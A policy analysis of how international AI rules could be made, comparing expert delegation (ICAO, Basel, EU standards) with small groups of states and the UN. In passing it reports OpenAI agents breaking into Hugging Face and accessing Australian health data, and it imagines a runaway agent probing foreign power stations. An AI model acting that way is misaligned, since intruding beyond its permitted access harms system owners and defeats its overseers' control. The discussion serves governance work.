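Before companies can report AI incidents, someone has to decide what counts as an incident, what a report must contain and when those rules need changing. Diplomats are poorly placed to do that. The usual alternative is *delegation*, in which politicians agree on an aim, such as stopping AI agents from breaking into other people's computers, and specialists write and revise the tests, thresholds and reporting formats that serve it. Governments may keep a right to object or opt out, but they don't reopen the aim whenever a detail changes.

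Civil aviation and banking have both relied on delegation for decades, aviation under a treaty and banking without one.

### Twelve thousand rules for aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Article 37 requires it to adopt standards on subjects such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and airworthiness, and to amend them when necessary. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

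Most proposals for ICAO standards go to a commission of aviation experts. Governments nominate its members, who are supposed to act independently of any state, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. The commission examines a proposal, asks states and international organisations for comments, and sends a final version to ICAO's Council, as the Polish Civil Aviation Authority explains. The Council, made up of 36 states elected by the full membership every three years, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A majority of all member states can reject a change before it takes effect.

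A state that cannot or will not comply has 60 days to *file a difference* with ICAO, which then informs all other states. States also have a good reason to comply, because under Article 40 of the convention (reproduced in the legal database PacLII), an aircraft certified as falling short of an international standard may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters.

ICAO says it typically takes about two years to adopt a proposed rule. Airlines then usually have several more months to prepare, so a single rule takes at least as long as an amendment to the shipping convention. Delegation in aviation saves time mainly because experts can work on hundreds of rules at once, without a diplomatic conference for each. ICAO can also act quickly. In February 2016 its Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes, and the ban took effect less than six weeks later.

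ICAO was much slower on climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to limit aviation emissions through ICAO, but ICAO's members didn't agree on a global scheme until October 2016. Experts knew how to measure fuel use, but governments disagreed about who should pay.

### Banking rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum rules for banks, such as how much capital they must hold against losses. Its 45 members are central banks and banking supervisors from 28 countries and other jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial regulator, KNF. Under its *Charter*, the Committee decides by consensus and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members promise to write each standard into their own rules by an agreed date and to let other members check that they have.

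Basel Committee reviewers compare a member's banking rules with the standard and publish a grade. Some members complained that the reviews were too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, but the reviewers also found ambiguities in the standards. Nobody reviews the UN's cyber norms this way, and doing so would at least show which governments had done anything to implement them.

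Basel standards take a long time. The public normally has 90 days to comment on a new standard and 45 on a technical amendment, but these comment periods are a small part of the process. The Basel Committee first proposed a standard on banks' holdings of crypto-assets in June 2021 and finished it in December 2022. The standard was due to apply from January 2025, but the Committee later postponed that to January 2026, about four and a half years after the first proposal.

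Even specialists can disagree for political reasons. The Committee's last big package after the 2008 financial crisis was about a year late, largely because members could not agree on one percentage. Many banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are, and the Committee wanted to limit how far those models could reduce the capital a bank must hold. A strict limit would cost European banks more than American ones. In December 2017 the members set the minimum at 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives, which was mostly a compromise between governments protecting their banks.

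### The network of AI institutes

Several governments already have specialists who test AI models, and in November 2024 these governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

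The network has run three joint testing exercises:

- In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes how they recorded choices such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers, so that they could see how differences in method affected the results.
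- In early 2025, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
- In mid-2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), has separate analyses for eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank them.

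These exercises produced better methods, but no model passed or failed as a result. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States. If it did not take part, the countries that did have only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, 20 months after the network began. It covers tests that a computer can grade, often with another AI model. Much of the advice concerns *capability elicitation*, which means trying to get a model's best performance. An evaluator who asks a question clumsily may conclude that a model can't do something when it can. The guidance also recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers, and watching for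 models that have seen the questions in training.

This is useful work that no diplomat could do. But the guidance leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and the interpretation of results. The guidance appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

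The same account summarises the French institute's advice that evaluators with limited resources should start by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The network as a whole has no such decision to make. A failed airworthiness inspection can keep a plane on the ground, but the network's members have not agreed on what any of them would do if a model failed a test.

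### Europe's late standards

Since 1985, European Union legislators have set "essential requirements" in product law and standards bodies have filled in the technical detail. A company that follows an approved standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must prove that it broke the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission wants such standards for the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security.

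These standards are for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, not for frontier models as such. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the private European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, to write them. Both work mainly through national standards bodies. The table shows what happened. The date of the request comes from the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the dates for the first standard from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

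| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by 30 April 2025 |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The law postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
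| 14 October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect |

The first standard was more than 14 months late and took legal effect nearly 41 months after it was requested. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything", which is an overstatement for a standard on quality management.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, a shortage of resources, requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. Handing the work to experts therefore did not remove the need for consensus. When the Commission reviewed the drafts, it found problems with their level of detail, how they fitted together and what they covered.

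An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, might have saved time. It dates from 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI. But the European Commission rejected it as a substitute because it defines "risk" differently from the AI Act. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, and engineers can't settle which of those matters more.

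The emergency measures reduced how much agreement was needed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that got a positive response in public consultation could skip the final vote, and its drafters would address any comments in the next edition. This is sensible for a technology that will soon require a new edition anyway, but the first edition may contain errors that commenters had already reported.

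By then the delay had pushed back the law's own deadlines. The duties for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Legislators postponed them by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

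Companies could legally have complied without the standards, so the delay didn't force the postponement. Many politicians and companies also wanted lighter rules regardless of the standards. But the late standards made the deadline harder to defend, because nobody had told companies how to meet it. The politicians were also faster than the experts this time. They changed the law about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, though postponing a duty is much easier than defining it.

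The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests that the form of delegation affects its speed. Independent experts began leading the drafting in the autumn of 2024 and published the code in July 2025, after about ten months and only about two months late. They consulted around a thousand participants but did not need their consensus. The code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, so fewer of its details had to be exactly right.

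### Who decides how much risk is too much?

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The law doesn't say how much risk that is. Somebody writing a standard then has to either leave the phrase vague, which is unhelpful, or decide how much risk is acceptable, which parliament avoided doing.

The choice would be harder still for frontier AI. Suppose experts estimate a probability *p* that releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe costing *H*, and the release would bring benefits of *B*. A government that compares only these amounts should block the model when *p* is greater than *B*/*H*. With benefits of $10 billion and a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A government that puts the cost at $100 trillion, perhaps because it gives more weight to future generations, sets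 the limit at 1 in 10,000. If the experts' estimate is 1 in 2,000, the first government allows the release and the second blocks it, even though they agree on every technical fact.

The benefits and the harm may also fall on different people. Most of the profit would go to the country where the company is based, while a pandemic would spread everywhere. A threshold that seems reasonable to the US government may therefore seem reckless to Kenya's, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

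Experts sometimes set acceptable levels of risk. In aviation, the experts who set minimum distances between planes often aim for no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each direction of separation. Governments don't hold summits about that number, because they, airlines and passengers all want to avoid collisions. Delegating a choice about risk is fairly easy when the people affected want much the same thing.

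AI researchers from rival countries agree on a good deal too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. But it describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk among the subjects that still need research. The Scientific Panel can't supply that policy either, since its terms forbid it to prescribe any.

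The *Singapore Consensus* also describes a problem where delegation would help immediately. For child sexual abuse images and fake nudes, the science is relatively mature, and the main obstacles are setting common standards and getting companies to use them. In the Digital Omnibus, European politicians have already banned AI systems meant to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it without adequate safeguards. Experts can now work out what adequate safeguards are without having to argue about whether the material is acceptable.

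### Industry, expertise and empty seats

The companies that build AI know most about it, so they can easily dominate a technical committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large firms dominated the writing of AI standards. The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's expertise, and cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also admitted that it had no official figures on participants' affiliations. If consultants don't have to name their clients, a survey that lists them as "independent" is weak evidence that they don't work for industry.

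The best defence is that the experts' decisions are not final. Commission officials attend the meetings, review each finished standard and can refuse to approve it, and national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and described this review as meaningful, but suggested ways to make the process more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). An AI body could go further and copy the Chicago Convention, which bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on ICAO's Council. The AI body could still take advice from company engineers.

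Outside review works only if the reviewers understand what they are reading, and most countries have few people who could judge a test of a frontier model. Taking part in standards work is also expensive. Organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups struggle with the length and cost of the European process, even though the EU gives them more than €4 million a year for it. A poor country's government would have similar trouble with a committee that meets for years.

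Joint testing is a partial answer because it lets members share the work and contribute what they know best. A laboratory in California may have excellent hackers but no Kiswahili speakers, so Kenya's participation improves the test as well as Kenya's own knowledge. But Kenya is the network's only African member, and other African countries depend on what the network publishes.

Countries without a seat can end up following rules they had no part in writing. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* observes that many countries outside the Committee have adopted its standards. The Committee consults them, and in theory they are free to refuse, but foreign investors may distrust a bank whose supervisor ignores the standards. A small country could face the same pressure over AI if the leading companies followed only the network's tests.

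ICAO offers a better model. All its members elect the Council, which must include the most important aviation states and represent all the main regions. States without a seat may take part, without a vote, in discussions that particularly affect them, and a majority of all members can reject a standard the Council adopts. A similar council for AI would give the United States and China influence but no veto, which might be why they would refuse to create one.

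### What experts could start on now

Expert bodies can do some tasks without a new agreement between governments. On others, they could start the preparatory work but would soon need an instruction that no one has given them.

| Task | What experts could do now | The missing political decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Agree on a common form, starting from the OECD's | Which companies must report, and to whom |
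| Testing agents | Write shared methods and build tests in more languages | Whether companies must admit testers before release |
| Containing agents | List good practice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs | What happens to a company that ignores the list |
| Limiting dangerous models | Measure how much a model helps an attacker | How much risk is acceptable, and who may block a release |

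The tasks in the middle column are worth doing even if no decisions follow. A company can use a good test voluntarily, and a government can copy it into national law. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups could discuss the list of good practice but can't adopt it.

For dangerous models, experts could also prepare several possible limits in advance. They might publish one set of test-score limits for governments willing to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and a stricter set for those that would accept only 1 in 10,000. Ministers could then choose between the two in an afternoon if they wanted to. But nobody can yet turn a test score into a reliable probability of catastrophe, so for now the experts' work would cause more delay than the ministers' decision.

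## Which tasks suit the UN, and which suit smaller groups of states?

Experts can design a form for reporting AI incidents, but governments have to decide who must fill it in and who gets to read it. The United States and China began deciding this between themselves in September 2026, when they agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The agreement came about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the two countries did not have to consult the other 191 members of the UN.

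Diplomats call an agreement *minilateral* if it involves a small group of states chosen for their shared interests or their influence over the issue. Governments have started several such initiatives on AI since 2022. All produced a text much faster than the UN produced its cyber norms, but most of those texts commit the participating states to very little.

### The record of the small groups

| Initiative | Members | From launch to text | Main promises | Evidence of compliance |
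|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | 5 months, May to October 2023 | A voluntary code for AI developers | Twenty organisations reported on themselves by 2025 |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | 5 months to the first declaration, June to November 2023 | Cooperation between states, and safety policies from companies | About ten of the first sixteen companies had published a policy by March 2025 |
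| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated it | 25 months, April 2022 to May 2024 | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None yet |
| US–China incident channel | Two | 4 months, May to September 2026 | Warnings of serious incidents | No warning made public |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | 12 months, July 2025 to July 2026 | Cooperation through a new body in Shanghai | Too early to say |

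The G7's code has eleven points, including testing models before release, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. In February 2025 the OECD invited developers to describe how they follow it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among those that did. Nobody checks the responses, so a company can answer every question and still run its tests carelessly, as OpenAI showed in July 2026.

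The summits began with a quick success. Britain announced the first one in June 2023, and that November both the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. Governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit.

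The companies did better than the governments. The table's figure of about ten comes from METR's count of published policies, though publishing a policy is easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model weeks before it published details of the safety tests. The company said it had kept them. The governments had agreed on no shared thresholds when they met in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even the general statement on inclusive AI. A year later in New Delhi, both joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a declaration that listed voluntary projects but set no limits.

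The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took longest because it wanted a treaty with binding duties on AI. Its committee agreed to exempt national security, and to let each party choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The treaty may therefore place few demands on the companies that build frontier AI. At the end of 2025, it still lacked the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

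China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos were among its founding members a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Guterres attended the signing. A year is fast for founding an international organisation, but Xinhua mentions only general aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and no duties that members could be shown to have neglected.

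Consensus is easier to reach in a small group, other things being equal. If each of *n* states independently has a probability *q* of blocking a text, the text passes with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance is 93 per cent for seven states, 75 per cent for 29 and 14 per cent for 193. But being small helps much less if the group's members are the states that disagree. Two states that each have a 60 per cent chance of blocking a text have a 16 per cent chance of passing it, about the same as the 193.

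Speed also depends on what a text requires of states. In the winter of 2023–24, all UN members negotiated the General Assembly's resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in only about three months. The UN can evidently be as quick as the G7 when a text requires no state to give anything up. Smaller groups have not yet shown that they can agree quickly on texts that require real concessions.

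### A line between Washington and Beijing

The US–China channel is the most promising of these initiatives, because the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials thought the talks would help the United States learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

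The US-China talks on AI began as part of the trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for warnings about AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and when it ended on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

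The White House called the channel a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. The different names are probably harmless. It matters more that neither government has explained who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

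玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, reports that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November. The two sides still had to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do about a government that doesn't report an incident. Without those answers, the agreement gives them little more than a way to contact each other.

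Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

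By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the separate November round of the dialogue had taken place. The leaders' meeting may have been meant to serve as that round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Whether the channel works will depend on what each government gains by using it. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and started probing Chinese power stations, US officials would have a strong reason to call, because China might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack. If the agent misbehaved only inside the laboratory, calling would reveal weak security to a rival and protect nobody in the short run. Governments will therefore probably use the channel to report accidents that have already crossed a border, but not those that could serve as early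 warnings.

A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September they also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, which may help.

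The competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The day after it, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Governments competing this way can agree to exchange warnings but are unlikely to agree on limits.

### What a meeting of all states can do

A direct line of communication between two governments does not help Australia, whose health statistics an OpenAI agent accessed. Many of the countries that runaway agents might harm build no frontier models and belong to few of the groups that discuss such models. All of these countries can attend the UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

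Egriselda López, who also chairs the Global Mechanism, ran the meeting with Estonia's Rein Tammsaar. In six months of preparation, governments, companies and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The programme covered opportunities, gaps between countries, safety and human rights. The meeting lasted two days, which is far too short for every government to negotiate on all four subjects, and states had not asked the Dialogue to write rules.

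The UN's Global Dialogue brought up problems that a group of AI builders might easily miss. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), records that developing countries need help testing AI, buying it sensibly and reporting incidents. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research group in Goa, called the lack of capacity for oversight one of the least-discussed divides in AI. Lacina Koné, who heads an African alliance for digital development, said people want better jobs, health, education and public services more than they want better AI.

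Linda Bonyo, the head of a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that too many of these discussions take place in Geneva. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, will be in New York, which is not much more accessible to people in Nairobi.

According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The UN is better suited to some of these than to others. One way to tell which is to sort them by how many countries have to contribute to a solution, as the economist Scott Barrett does with international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

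For some problems, one excellent effort is enough. If a single institute works out how to test whether an agent hides its intentions and publishes the method, every country can use it. Other problems depend on the least careful country, as with smallpox, which could have spread again from any country that failed to eradicate it. Misuse of open-weight models is closer to smallpox, because a criminal can run a copy anywhere. Limits on building frontier models fall in between, since they need cooperation from the few states with the computing power but from hardly any others.

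This suggests a division of labour in which the states that build frontier AI would handle urgent incidents, testing and limits among themselves. The UN would supply evidence that all governments can trust, help for those that need it, and a way for the rest of the world to influence the rules those states set and then adopt them. The Center on International Cooperation observes that AI governance is now under way at three scales, in coalitions of like-minded states, in the US–China deal and at the UN, where the other efforts "might eventually meet".

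Handling AI incidents takes both the UN and smaller groups of states. Two governments can exchange a warning within an hour, but the next victim may be in another country. Either government could also send a short version of its warning through the UN's existing directory of cyber contacts, which covers many countries. This would require no new treaty, but Washington or Beijing would have to admit an embarrassing accident to the whole world instead of one rival.

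### How a club's rules spread

Small groups have written rules for the world before. In July 1989, the G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with 16 members, to stop criminals from laundering drug money. Nine months later it published 40 recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers. Its members applied the recommendations first and reviewed one another's progress.

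FATF later put pressure on non-members. In June 2000, it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, all outside the group and most of them small islands. Foreign banks became wary of customers from the listed places, and their governments soon began changing their laws. FATF removed the last name from the list in 2006. In July 2005, the Security Council strongly urged all states to follow FATF's recommendations. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them, mostly through regional bodies that use the same standards.

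The listed governments resented being judged by rules they had not helped to write. They also accused FATF's members of hypocrisy, because American states such as Delaware let people set up companies without naming the real owners. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which was on the first list, will co-chair the Global Dialogue in 2027, and its experience may influence its diplomats' views on how a small group of states should treat outsiders.

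Getting many countries to adopt laws also proved easier than getting results from them. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, but that many were still poor at using them to catch offenders.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer parallel for frontier AI, because it began with rivals who controlled a dangerous technology. In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started meeting in London the next year. They agreed on common export rules in 1977 and published them in January 1978. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

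Developing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the suppliers were now deciding among themselves who could have it. In 2008 the members made things worse by exempting India, at American urging, from rules written in response to India's own nuclear test. India applied for membership in 2016, but the group decides by consensus, and China has led the opposition ever since. A small group can therefore also leave a question unresolved for a decade.

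Both groups had something outsiders needed. Banks everywhere want to do business in New York and London, and a country without nuclear technology has to buy it from somebody. The United States and China have similar leverage in AI, because most countries depend on models and chips from one or the other. If they sold access to their best models only to countries that reported AI incidents, the reporting rule would spread quickly and cause the same anger.

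UN endorsement would have to come sooner, though. FATF wrote its rules in nine months, but the Security Council endorsed them sixteen years after the G7 founded FATF. If the length of task that AI agents can finish doubles every four to five months, it would double about twice in nine months. An endorsement that took sixteen years would be useless. The founding states could shorten the wait by showing their draft rules to the Global Dialogue in the first year, when other governments could still change them, and by paying for training before anyone draws up a blacklist.

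### The countries left out

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the G7 process and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Most of those 118 are in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

Defenders of small groups can reply that these countries build no frontier models, so a limit on building them would give them nothing to do. That is true of limits on training but of almost nothing else. Even without a frontier laboratory, Kenya has a power grid that an agent can break into and a health ministry that has to choose between two chatbots. Defenders can also reply that the number has probably fallen, given how many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration or joined China's organisation. This reply is weak, because a country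 can sign a finished text without having helped shape it.

For some tasks, a small group of states can acceptably exclude others if it publishes its decisions and lets other states join once they start building frontier models. Excluding states is much harder to justify when the group tells them how to use AI.

### Rival clubs and easy forums

Several small groups may also divide the world between them. In November 2026, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive circles and to drawing ideological lines in AI (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China had founded its own organisation four months earlier. If each side wrote its own safety tests, a company in Jakarta might have to pass both, and each government could dismiss the other's tests as disguised trade barriers.

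The blocs are not yet fixed. Indonesia signed the Bletchley declaration and also joined China's organisation, and other countries can also belong to both camps. The incident channel connects the two leaders directly. The nuclear exporters wrote common rules during the Cold War, although they were restricting other countries more than themselves, which is easier.

Having several forums also lets governments choose the least demanding one. A state could ignore the calls for red lines, endorse the New Delhi declaration, join the organisation in Shanghai and truthfully say that it supports international cooperation on safe AI, without being obliged to do anything in particular.

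But governments sometimes need a second forum to get around a veto in the first, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, so closing the alternatives would do more harm than good. FATF's regional bodies offer a better remedy, because a country can join a different body without escaping the common standard. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, made a similar point at the Global Dialogue, saying that effective governance connects different approaches through shared standards and evidence. The UN could start with a public register of what each government and company has promised in any forum and whether they have kept those promises. Such a register would have exposed the missing Seoul thresholds by the spring of 2025.

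### "Global governance" and the United States

The United States might refuse to take part in any of this, because its representatives have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, at the Security Council and elsewhere. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

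American officials have been more flexible in practice. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and a day later the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Since then, Trump has agreed to the incident channel and to human involvement in major military decisions. His government seems to object much less to a deal if it can negotiate directly with China and no international body administers the result. This is the best argument for starting with a small group, because the United States would probably have objected to a UN text with the same content.

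The argument for using a smaller group instead of the UN works for warnings, and perhaps for exchanging test methods. It doesn't work for limits on frontier models, which Trump opposes, whoever writes them, because they would hold back American companies. Moving that subject from the UN to a private meeting between Trump and Xi would remove 191 potential objectors, but Trump's objection, which is the decisive one, would remain.

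### Matching tasks to forums

| Task | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings about runaway agents | The US–China channel, then the UN's directory of cyber contacts | Two governments can act within hours, but the victims may be anywhere |
| Methods for testing frontier models | The network of AI institutes, preferably with China | One good method serves everyone, and few countries have the experts |
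| Limits on building frontier models | The United States and China, then other builders | A limit without them would achieve little, though the United States is unwilling at present |
| Rules on using AI and open-weight models | The UN | People can run a copy in any country, so every government has to take part |
| Shared evidence on risks | The Scientific Panel | Governments outside the clubs need a source that no club controls |
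| Money and training for poorer countries | The UN, with donors | The recipients have a seat there, and willing donors can start without the United States |
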